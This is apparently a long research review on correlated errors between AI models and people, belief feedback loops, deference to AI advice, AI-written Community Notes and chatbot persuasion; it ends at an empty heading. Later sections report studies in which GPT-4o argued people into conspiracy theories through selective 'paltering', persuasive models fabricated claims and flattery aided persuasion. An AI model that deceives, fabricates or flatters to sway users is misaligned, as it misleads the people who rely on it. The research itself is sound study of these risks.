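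Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.77 when the models estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. This figure overstates how far the models share mistakes, because some events are unpredictable. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads miss by the same amount on every toss, so their errors correlate perfectly. On the same questions, the pooled forecast of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Unpredictability can't account for more error than the pooled forecast had, so it explains at most about half of the models' error.

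### What to expect by chance

The 33 percent baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one of them instead attracted 70 percent of errors and the other two 15 percent each, two models that err independently would agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 percent of the questions they both got wrong. That is not far below the 60 percent on HELM.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to work out how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Much less agreement then remained to explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, pairs scored about 0.17 if their writing was most alike and 0.09 if it was least alike. (The researchers measured likeness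 by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's.)

Tieman and Markou's baseline shows whether two models are more alike than models in general, so it would not reveal a misconception common to all 38. In a belief loop, a wrong answer that every model is prone to choose is a correlated error whatever its cause, so the simpler baseline is more relevant here.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

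*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows that shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Fifteen models answered the benchmark's 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, without web access. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while individual models scored from 0.577 to 0.905, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest.

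The vote beat the average model, which was right on about 75 percent of the questions. But if 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, a majority would be right on about 98 percent. Shared errors therefore prevented most of the improvement that voting could have produced.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer, but no unsupervised rule can recover it. The figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7 percent of questions.

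The 87 percent also has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how the figure was calculated. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. But if the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models choosing at random would average 67 percent, and a question that only one model failed would automatically score 100 percent.

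### When the test is wrong

Some apparent errors result from problems with the question. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, two referred to a document the models never received, one depended on a 2024 ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues classify others as ambiguous or as matters of contested doctrine.

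Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. On six of these, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Questions where nearly all models agree on an answer the key marks wrong may therefore be a good place to look for mistakes in the key.

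Questions with wrong official answers account for a larger share of a model's marked errors as the model improves. Suppose that 3 percent of the official answers are wrong and that models know the right ones. These questions then make up about 8 percent of the marked errors for a model that scores 60 percent, but half for a model that scores 94 percent. Two strong models will give the same answers to all of these questions and be marked wrong each time. This could explain part of the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors.

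Wrong official answers can't explain shared errors in general. Bradley found that most official answers were correct, but that all 37 models chose the same wrong options far more often than chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error on each question by only about 5 percent.

Bradley also found a kind of error that may not reflect any belief. GPT-4o answered nine problems 1,200 times each without the passages they referred to, and on three of them it picked the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and left only the answer options, the model still chose some options much more often than others. Models that give the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test may therefore share a tendency to choose certain phrases rather than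 a misconception.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives the worst model the same weight as the best and treats near-copies as independent sources. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) instead trained a program to choose among the answers of three small open models, based on how similar the answers were, how confident each model was and how accurate each had been before. Across four benchmarks, the program was right 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for the best single model and 52.2 percent for a majority vote. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the program chose a plausible falsehood 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for a majority vote.

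The experiment was small, with 200 test questions per benchmark, but it shows that a program can sometimes identify when the minority answer is correct. The program learned when to overrule the majority from about 3,200 questions with known answers. In a belief loop, such answers have to come from outside the loop, and they may not be available for the questions people disagree about most. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a method that gives less weight to agreement between judges whose errors correlate, but no fixed rule it tested worked best for every pattern of shared error.

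According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weak forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a strong but redundant model. For example, if a model is typically off by 10, averaging it with an equally good model whose errors correlate with its own at 0.8 reduces the typical error to 9.5. Combining it instead with a person who is typically off by 14, but whose errors are independent of the model's, reduces the typical error to 8.1 if the two are weighted optimally.

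### Doctors and models on the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform for doctors. They had 40,762 diagnoses from physicians and asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases. In the cases that a given model missed entirely, physicians listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model. That figure would have been 51 percent if physicians' and models' errors were independent, and zero if they were identical. Their errors therefore overlapped, but far from completely. When both were wrong, a physician and a model ranked the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did.

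Zöller and colleagues then pooled the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses that ranked higher and to sources with a better record. Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician. Adding the worst model, which did worse than the average physician, still generally helped a panel of physicians slightly. At every panel size they tested, adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician.

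Unlike the vote on Colombian law, the five models' combined list also did better than any single model's at including the right diagnosis in its top five. Weighting probably helped, as did the open format. The medical vocabulary used in the study contains more than 83,000 disorders, so models that err tend to give different wrong diagnoses, which leaves the right one with more support. With only four options, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

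The models are now old, and the platform's editors may have favored instructive cases over routine ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as the most that clinics could expect.

### People and newer models

A broader study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found a similar difference between human and model errors. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

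The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0 percent accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the two sources on 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human answers, but even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. Some of the 12.7 percent may be luck, since a coin toss on a question with two possible answers would correct half of a model's mistakes. The researchers also chose tasks that are hard for models, so the figure doesn't show how often people can correct a model in everyday use.

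Seeing Sonnet's suggested answers also made committees less independent of it. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 percent of the time, but those that saw its answers were right only 20.6 percent of the time.

How much the errors of people and models overlap varies greatly by task. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of fine-tuned models and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 pitches for management research. The models alone were right on 32, the experts alone on 13, and both on 24. Both were wrong on the other 20, very close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. In forecasting, however, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated, strongly so on the benchmark ForecastBench. Prompting the models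 to take a contrarian view or to correct for human errors did not reliably change the correlation.

The errors probably overlap partly because models learned from people. In Spiro's data, human forecasters before ChatGPT overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models. Across five topics, human and model biases correlated at 0.87. This pattern suggests that models may have inherited people's mistakes, but it covers only five topics, and the technology figure comes from only 16 questions.

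Inherited mistakes may also spread more easily. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model more readily adopts a wrong answer from an outside source when it matches a mistake the model was already likely to make. A false claim that started with one chatbot is probably a mistake that the next chatbot to read it is also prone to make.

### The range of claims in chatbot answers

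Sources can also be less independent than they look because they repeat the same selection of facts, whether or not those facts are true. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the range of claims in chatbot answers with the range in web search results. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

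Their measure of diversity is

D = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of all claims that belong to one group. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 70 percent of the total and the others 10 percent each, D falls to about 2.6.

The researchers compared the models with up to 40 top Google results per topic. Search had an average diversity score of 3,110, and GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7 percent more diverse, and the real gap is probably larger because of how the researchers matched the samples. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) presents GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but GPT-5's score is 16 percent lower than Google's. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, claims about local topics matched the English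 Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one.

But diversity rose over successive generations in every family of models except Qwen, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. The study also measured the diversity of claims, not their accuracy, so a model that left out a popular myth would score lower than a search page that included it. The result still matters when combined with the evidence on shared errors, because people who get the same selection of claims are less likely to come across one that would correct their errors.

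### Measuring errors as reliance grows

All these studies measure errors at one point in time, but the loop's direction depends on how they change as people rely more on models. Suppose each person's own errors are independent, a model's errors are of the same typical size, and people give the model's answer a weight w. A person's error is then (1 − w) times their own plus w times the model's. The correlation between a person's error and the model's is

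w / √(w² + (1 − w)²),

and the correlation between two people's errors is the square of that.

| Weight on the model | Correlation, person and model | Correlation, two people | Typical error, one person | Typical error, very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 7.6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 5 |

Individuals become more accurate while the crowd becomes less accurate. The correlation between people's errors and models' errors rises well before the correlation between different people's errors, so measuring the first would give an earlier warning.

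Spiro came closest to measuring such a change. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict. Most of that movement was also toward the truth. After allowing for movement toward the truth, Spiro estimated that forecasts had moved 2.3 percent of the way toward the models (95 percent interval −2.7 to 7.3 percent). The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the paper's own standard error implies about 1,300. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and the study period ended only months after the launch, when few of them would have relied on a chatbot.

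A better test would follow ordinary people for several years and randomly encourage some of them to use AI. Everyone would regularly answer new questions whose answers later become known, and researchers would put the same questions to the leading models. A comparison group is needed because human and model errors can also become more correlated when both improve and only the unpredictable part of their errors remains. If the errors of the people encouraged to use AI became more correlated with the models' errors, and their pooled answers became less accurate than the comparison group's, that would support the view that shared errors compound. If their pooled answers became more accurate despite the higher correlation, the models' knowledge would have improved accuracy more than the loss of independence reduced it.

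## Whether people go on judging for themselves

The less often people reach their own conclusions, the more closely their errors come to match the models' errors. Independent conclusions act as a check on the belief loop. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question that 60 percent of its readers would have got right alone. If they all work out an answer before reading the chatbot's, 60 percent of them have a reason to object, but none do if they all just adopt its answer. People who judge for themselves also add new information. Someone who examines a patient or rereads a contract may notice something that no training text contains, and what they write about it is new evidence for the next model.

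### How people learn an AI's bias

In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot created a small belief loop in the laboratory. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. The network classified new groups of faces as "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

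The network was slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from (66 percent right, compared with 63), but its bias was five times as large. One would expect both results from a system that always gives the most probable answer, as a language model does near temperature zero. When the network can't distinguish what a group of faces shows, it gives whichever answer was more common in training. Glickman and Sharot checked this with artificial data. When the training answers were accurate apart from a 3-point tilt towards "sad", the network's bias was also 3 points, but when the answers were random with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time.

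Fifty new people then did the task. They worked alone at first and answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For each of the next 300 groups of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's and decided whether to change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed it 33 percent of the time. They also learned the network's bias, and the share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 51 percent in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last.

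People who worked with human partners didn't become significantly more biased, and they changed their answer in only 11 percent of disagreements. One reason is that the human partners, who answered "sad" 55 percent of the time, had less bias to pass on. Another is how people regard AI. The rate of "sad" answers rose from 50.5 to 55.3 percent when participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and from 49.0 to 54.6 percent when they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so the experiment covered only one pass through the loop and doesn't show how far the bias would eventually grow.

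In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving from left to right, and worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors as large on average as the biased one's. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. The one with random errors caused no significant shift. The accurate one reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the biased algorithm produced a bias of about 5 points and the accurate one reduced the error by 3.6 points, and both effects grew with practice.

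So contact with an AI can improve people's unaided judgment as well as damage it. But the accurate algorithm was programmed with the right answers, which a model that had learned from other people's estimates would not have. People also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 percent of the time. Participants were shown six people, each with a different combination of race and sex, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before viewing the generated images and 38 percent afterwards. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change. The question has no clear right answer, so the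 result is better evidence that the images influenced participants' judgments than that they made those judgments less accurate.

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last. Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* describes related experiments from 2023 by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute. Participants classified dot patterns as healthy or diseased tissue with the help of a fake diagnostic AI. After the advice stopped, they kept making the AI's typical mistake on new images, even though 80 percent of participants in one experiment had noticed that the AI made errors. None of the participants were medical professionals, who might have been harder to mislead.

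### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can say so, which keeps a guess from entering the feedback loop. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects this habit. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and let some participants consult it.

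In the first two experiments, people without AI answered "I don't know" or the equivalent 36 and 44 percent of the time. People who could ask the AI gave such answers 6 and 3 percent of the time. The other three experiments also measured accuracy, and in them some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically.

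| Experiment | Reward for accuracy | Declined, without / with AI | Correct, without / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Without rewards, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it. Since they also hardly ever declined to answer, they were wrong about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for people without AI. Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When there was no reward, confidence averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it. When there was a reward, it averaged 38 without AI and 74 with it.

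Rewards undid some of the harm from access to the AI. People asked for advice less often and regained about a third of the accuracy they had lost. Their willingness to decline recovered by about a fifth in Studies 3 and 4 and hardly at all in Study 2. In Study 3, people with AI still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for those without it.

These experiments can't show whether ordinary AI advice does more harm than good, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the advice was wrong. People without AI were right only about 28 percent of the time, so following advice that was right more often than that would have made them more accurate. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered five of the six questions correctly. It may also have been reasonable for people to answer based on an AI's advice. If a right answer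 gains as much as a wrong answer loses, answering is better than not answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and many people would expect a chatbot to be right more often than that.

When that expectation was mistaken in the experiments, people who would have guessed differently, or not at all, gave answers that came from the same model. In a belief loop, the data reaching a later model would then contain confident agreement instead of scattered guesses and admissions of ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

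### Checking an AI's work

People had little except memory to help them answer the film questions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) instead gave 2,784 people the evidence they needed. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Developers use this kind of review to produce training data, so a mistake that reviewers miss can pass directly into the next model.

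Reviewers were worst at catching the errors that took some understanding to spot. They caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the definitions appeared on every screen.

Reviewers flagged fewer figures as wrong when they had to enter the correct value for each one they flagged. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect. It was a weaker incentive than the film experiments offered, because most reviewers could expect to get nothing, and money also can't help someone who doesn't understand the definitions.

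People who had expressed scepticism about AI a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours people who object a lot. For example, a sceptic who caught 80 percent of errors and wrongly rejected 20 percent of correct figures would be right 80 percent of the time, however many figures were wrong. A more trusting reviewer who caught 60 percent of errors and wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct figures would be right 73 percent of the time if four figures in seven were wrong, but 88.5 percent of the time if only one in twenty were.

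How much people should object therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, which they are slow to learn. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and estimated its accuracy as they went. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, someone might expect an AI to be right 80 percent of the time and hold that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. If the AI then got only five of the next ten answers right, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 65 percent, but a person who moved half as far would still expect 72 or 73 percent.

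People also carried trust over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Carrying trust over is sensible if a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others, but it can lead someone to trust a chatbot's medical advice because it fixed their grammar. Whether people relied on the AI depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. A model that improves on easily checked tasks could therefore gain trust on questions where nobody notices its mistakes.

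People don't always defer too much to AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed displays of the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. In breast screening, a second radiologist normally reviews the first one's reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. The study had only four second readers, but it suggests that specialists who can see the evidence keep using their own judgment.

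### Judging before seeing the answer

A simple way to protect people's own judgment is to have them commit to an answer before the AI shows its own, because first impressions are hard to dislodge. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people that varied whether shoppers saw an AI summary or customer reviews of a product first. The summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews influenced them about equally in either position. The shoppers rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the summary's effect.

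Committing to an estimate first doesn't stop people from moving towards the AI's afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people working on pathology images moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and relied on the AI more under time pressure. Moving towards the AI's estimate can improve theirs if the AI is better at the task than they are.

In a randomised trial with 70 physicians, those who judged cases before seeing an AI's opinion were no more accurate than those who saw it first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave them written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnoses with theirs. The judge-first group scored 75 percent before consulting the AI and 82 percent after revising their answers. The AI-first group scored 85 percent, and the difference between 82 and 85 percent was not statistically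 significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did significantly better, by about 9 points. The AI alone scored 87 percent.

In the judge-first version, physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but those answers seem to have influenced its own. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A physician who got back their own diagnoses could easily mistake them for an independent second opinion. Withholding the physician's answers from the AI until it had finished its own analysis would avoid this.

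The trial measured how well physicians did on the case in front of them. By that measure, an answer given before seeing the AI's has little value if the AI is better. Such answers also matter for the feedback between AI and human beliefs, because they record what people think without AI. Developers could use them to look for errors that people and models don't share, but only if someone keeps the first answers as well as the revised ones.

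Another design keeps people's judgments separate throughout. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. On yes-or-no questions this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but it needs the second person only when the first two disagree. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the result is right with probability

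p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

With people right 70 percent of the time and an AI right 77 percent of the time, that comes to 81 percent.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to fake video detection. They combined answers people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

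The reason is that people who received advice tended to stick to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they accepted its answer only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of such cases. But when the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, whereas the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47 percent of cases. People judging independently often made the same mistakes as the AI, as the medical diagnosis data also showed.

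The tree therefore did about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right only about 53 percent of the time. The tree would also do badly wherever people and the AI share a misconception. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well when people know that someone else may settle the case.

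Keeping people's answers separate from the AI's protects only their judgment on the current case. In Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, people gave their own answer first on every trial, yet those first answers still came to reflect the AI's bias. A radiologist who has seen an AI's readings for years may no longer be independent of it, even when reading a scan alone. Protecting human judgment over the long run probably requires regular cases in which people get no AI advice, ideally with later feedback about what was true.

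### AI-written notes and human raters

X's Community Notes is the largest test described here of a system in which AI proposes answers and people decide which to accept. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to submit AI-written notes, which raters see labelled as AI-written.

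Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such writer for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage was smaller among raters further from the centre, especially on the right. Raters described the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced. 13 percent of the AI's notes reached the public, compared with 18 percent of the human notes, but the AI usually received posts later than the human writers, so its notes collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes had significantly higher helpfulness scores.

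X's team then scaled up AI writing. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes shown per day rose by 86 percent. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and they reject most of those the AI proposes.

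This check is less independent than it looks, because the AI learns from the raters. X's team trained one of its writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other models predict how raters will respond and discard drafts that are likely to fail, and another deletes published proposals after as few as three poor ratings. The writing model therefore gets better at winning raters' approval, but this makes its notes more accurate only if raters can tell which notes are true. Requiring agreement between opposing camps removes biases that divide the raters, but not biases they share. If both camps believe the same myth, a note that corrects it may never appear, and later versions of the model will learn not to propose it.

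Neither study checked whether the AI's notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published in 2024, before AI writers joined. Li and Bakker's AI writer had a clear advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where established sources exist, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do best on fast-moving topics. That would fit a division of labour in which AI uses information already on record and people add new information.

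It is uncertain whether people will keep judging posts for themselves. Among posts with a publicly shown note, 42 percent had proposed notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note, found it good enough and didn't write their own. If so, the AI saved them effort but also replaced some research they would have done independently. A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that human note-writing has shrunk somewhat. For every 100 notes shown per day before AI writers arrived, 186 were shown a year later. If X's AI writer still produced 52 percent of them, everyone else, including the other AI writers, produced about 89. However, the two figures come from different months, and use of the platform may have changed for other reasons.

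X could measure this by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts for a few days. If volunteers wrote many more notes on those posts, the AI would be replacing some human research as well as adding to it. Independent fact-checkers could then grade the notes from both groups of posts without knowing who wrote them. X could repeat the test every year to see whether people who had spent more time with AI notes were becoming worse at finding errors without them.

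## Whether chatbots correct the people who talk to them

Everyone who sees a post sees the same Community Note, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used such conversations to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Much of the hope that AI will correct public misconceptions comes from this result. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a later experiment by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues, in which a chatbot's arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that people changed their minds because of the arguments rather than because they saw AI as an authority.

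### Arguing for and against the same theory

A chatbot can also argue for a false claim. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is harder for a chatbot to persuade people of a conspiracy theory than to talk them out of one. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Another AI system rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims, also from 0 to 100.

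| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing against | Change in belief, arguing for | Accuracy of claims, against / for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 | 79 / 70 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 89 / 77 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.2 | +4.8 | 91 / 90 |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in the theory about as well as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. When the model argued for the theory, people rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more. However, debunking produced more large changes of mind. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 8 percent when it argued for it.

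Telling the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half and left debunking almost as effective. The rise shrank partly because in about 15 percent of conversations the model did not really argue for the theory. It often started to, then presented facts against it, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief still rose by about 8 points, even though the model's claims were nearly all accurate. The model could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The paper calls this paltering, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss it.

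The new beliefs were easy to reverse. Immediately after the first conversation, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, and ended below its original level. But someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot in everyday life isn't told that they were misled, and may have repeated the claim to others by the time a correction arrives.

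People could protect themselves by learning which chatbots to trust, but they seem to need someone to tell them the correct answers first. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a model that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. True answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. Flattery was the tactic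 most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Talking to a chatbot therefore does little by itself to make people's beliefs more accurate. The effect depends mainly on which claims the chatbot argues for and whether people later find out if those claims were true.

### Why persuasive models make more false claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to persuade them, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most effective of the eight strategies they tried was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

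The most persuasive strategy, concentrating on facts, also made the leading models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, compared with an average of 16 percent across all conditions.

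Rand, who worked on the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and makes some up, according to AIhub. If so, false claims are a by-product of persuasion and contribute little to it. Two other results support this. Telling one large model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by nearly 5 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive they were. Developers could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, but they would have to aim for accuracy. When the researchers instead chose whichever reply they predicted would be most persuasive, models that hadn't been through a developer's own training became more persuasive and less accurate.

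The quantity of information a chatbot gives seems to matter a great deal to how well it persuades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was better at changing people's minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. Someone who gets twenty claims in a few minutes can't check many of them, so giving a lot of information helps a chatbot create misconceptions as well as correct them.

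### Two trials that scored people's beliefs

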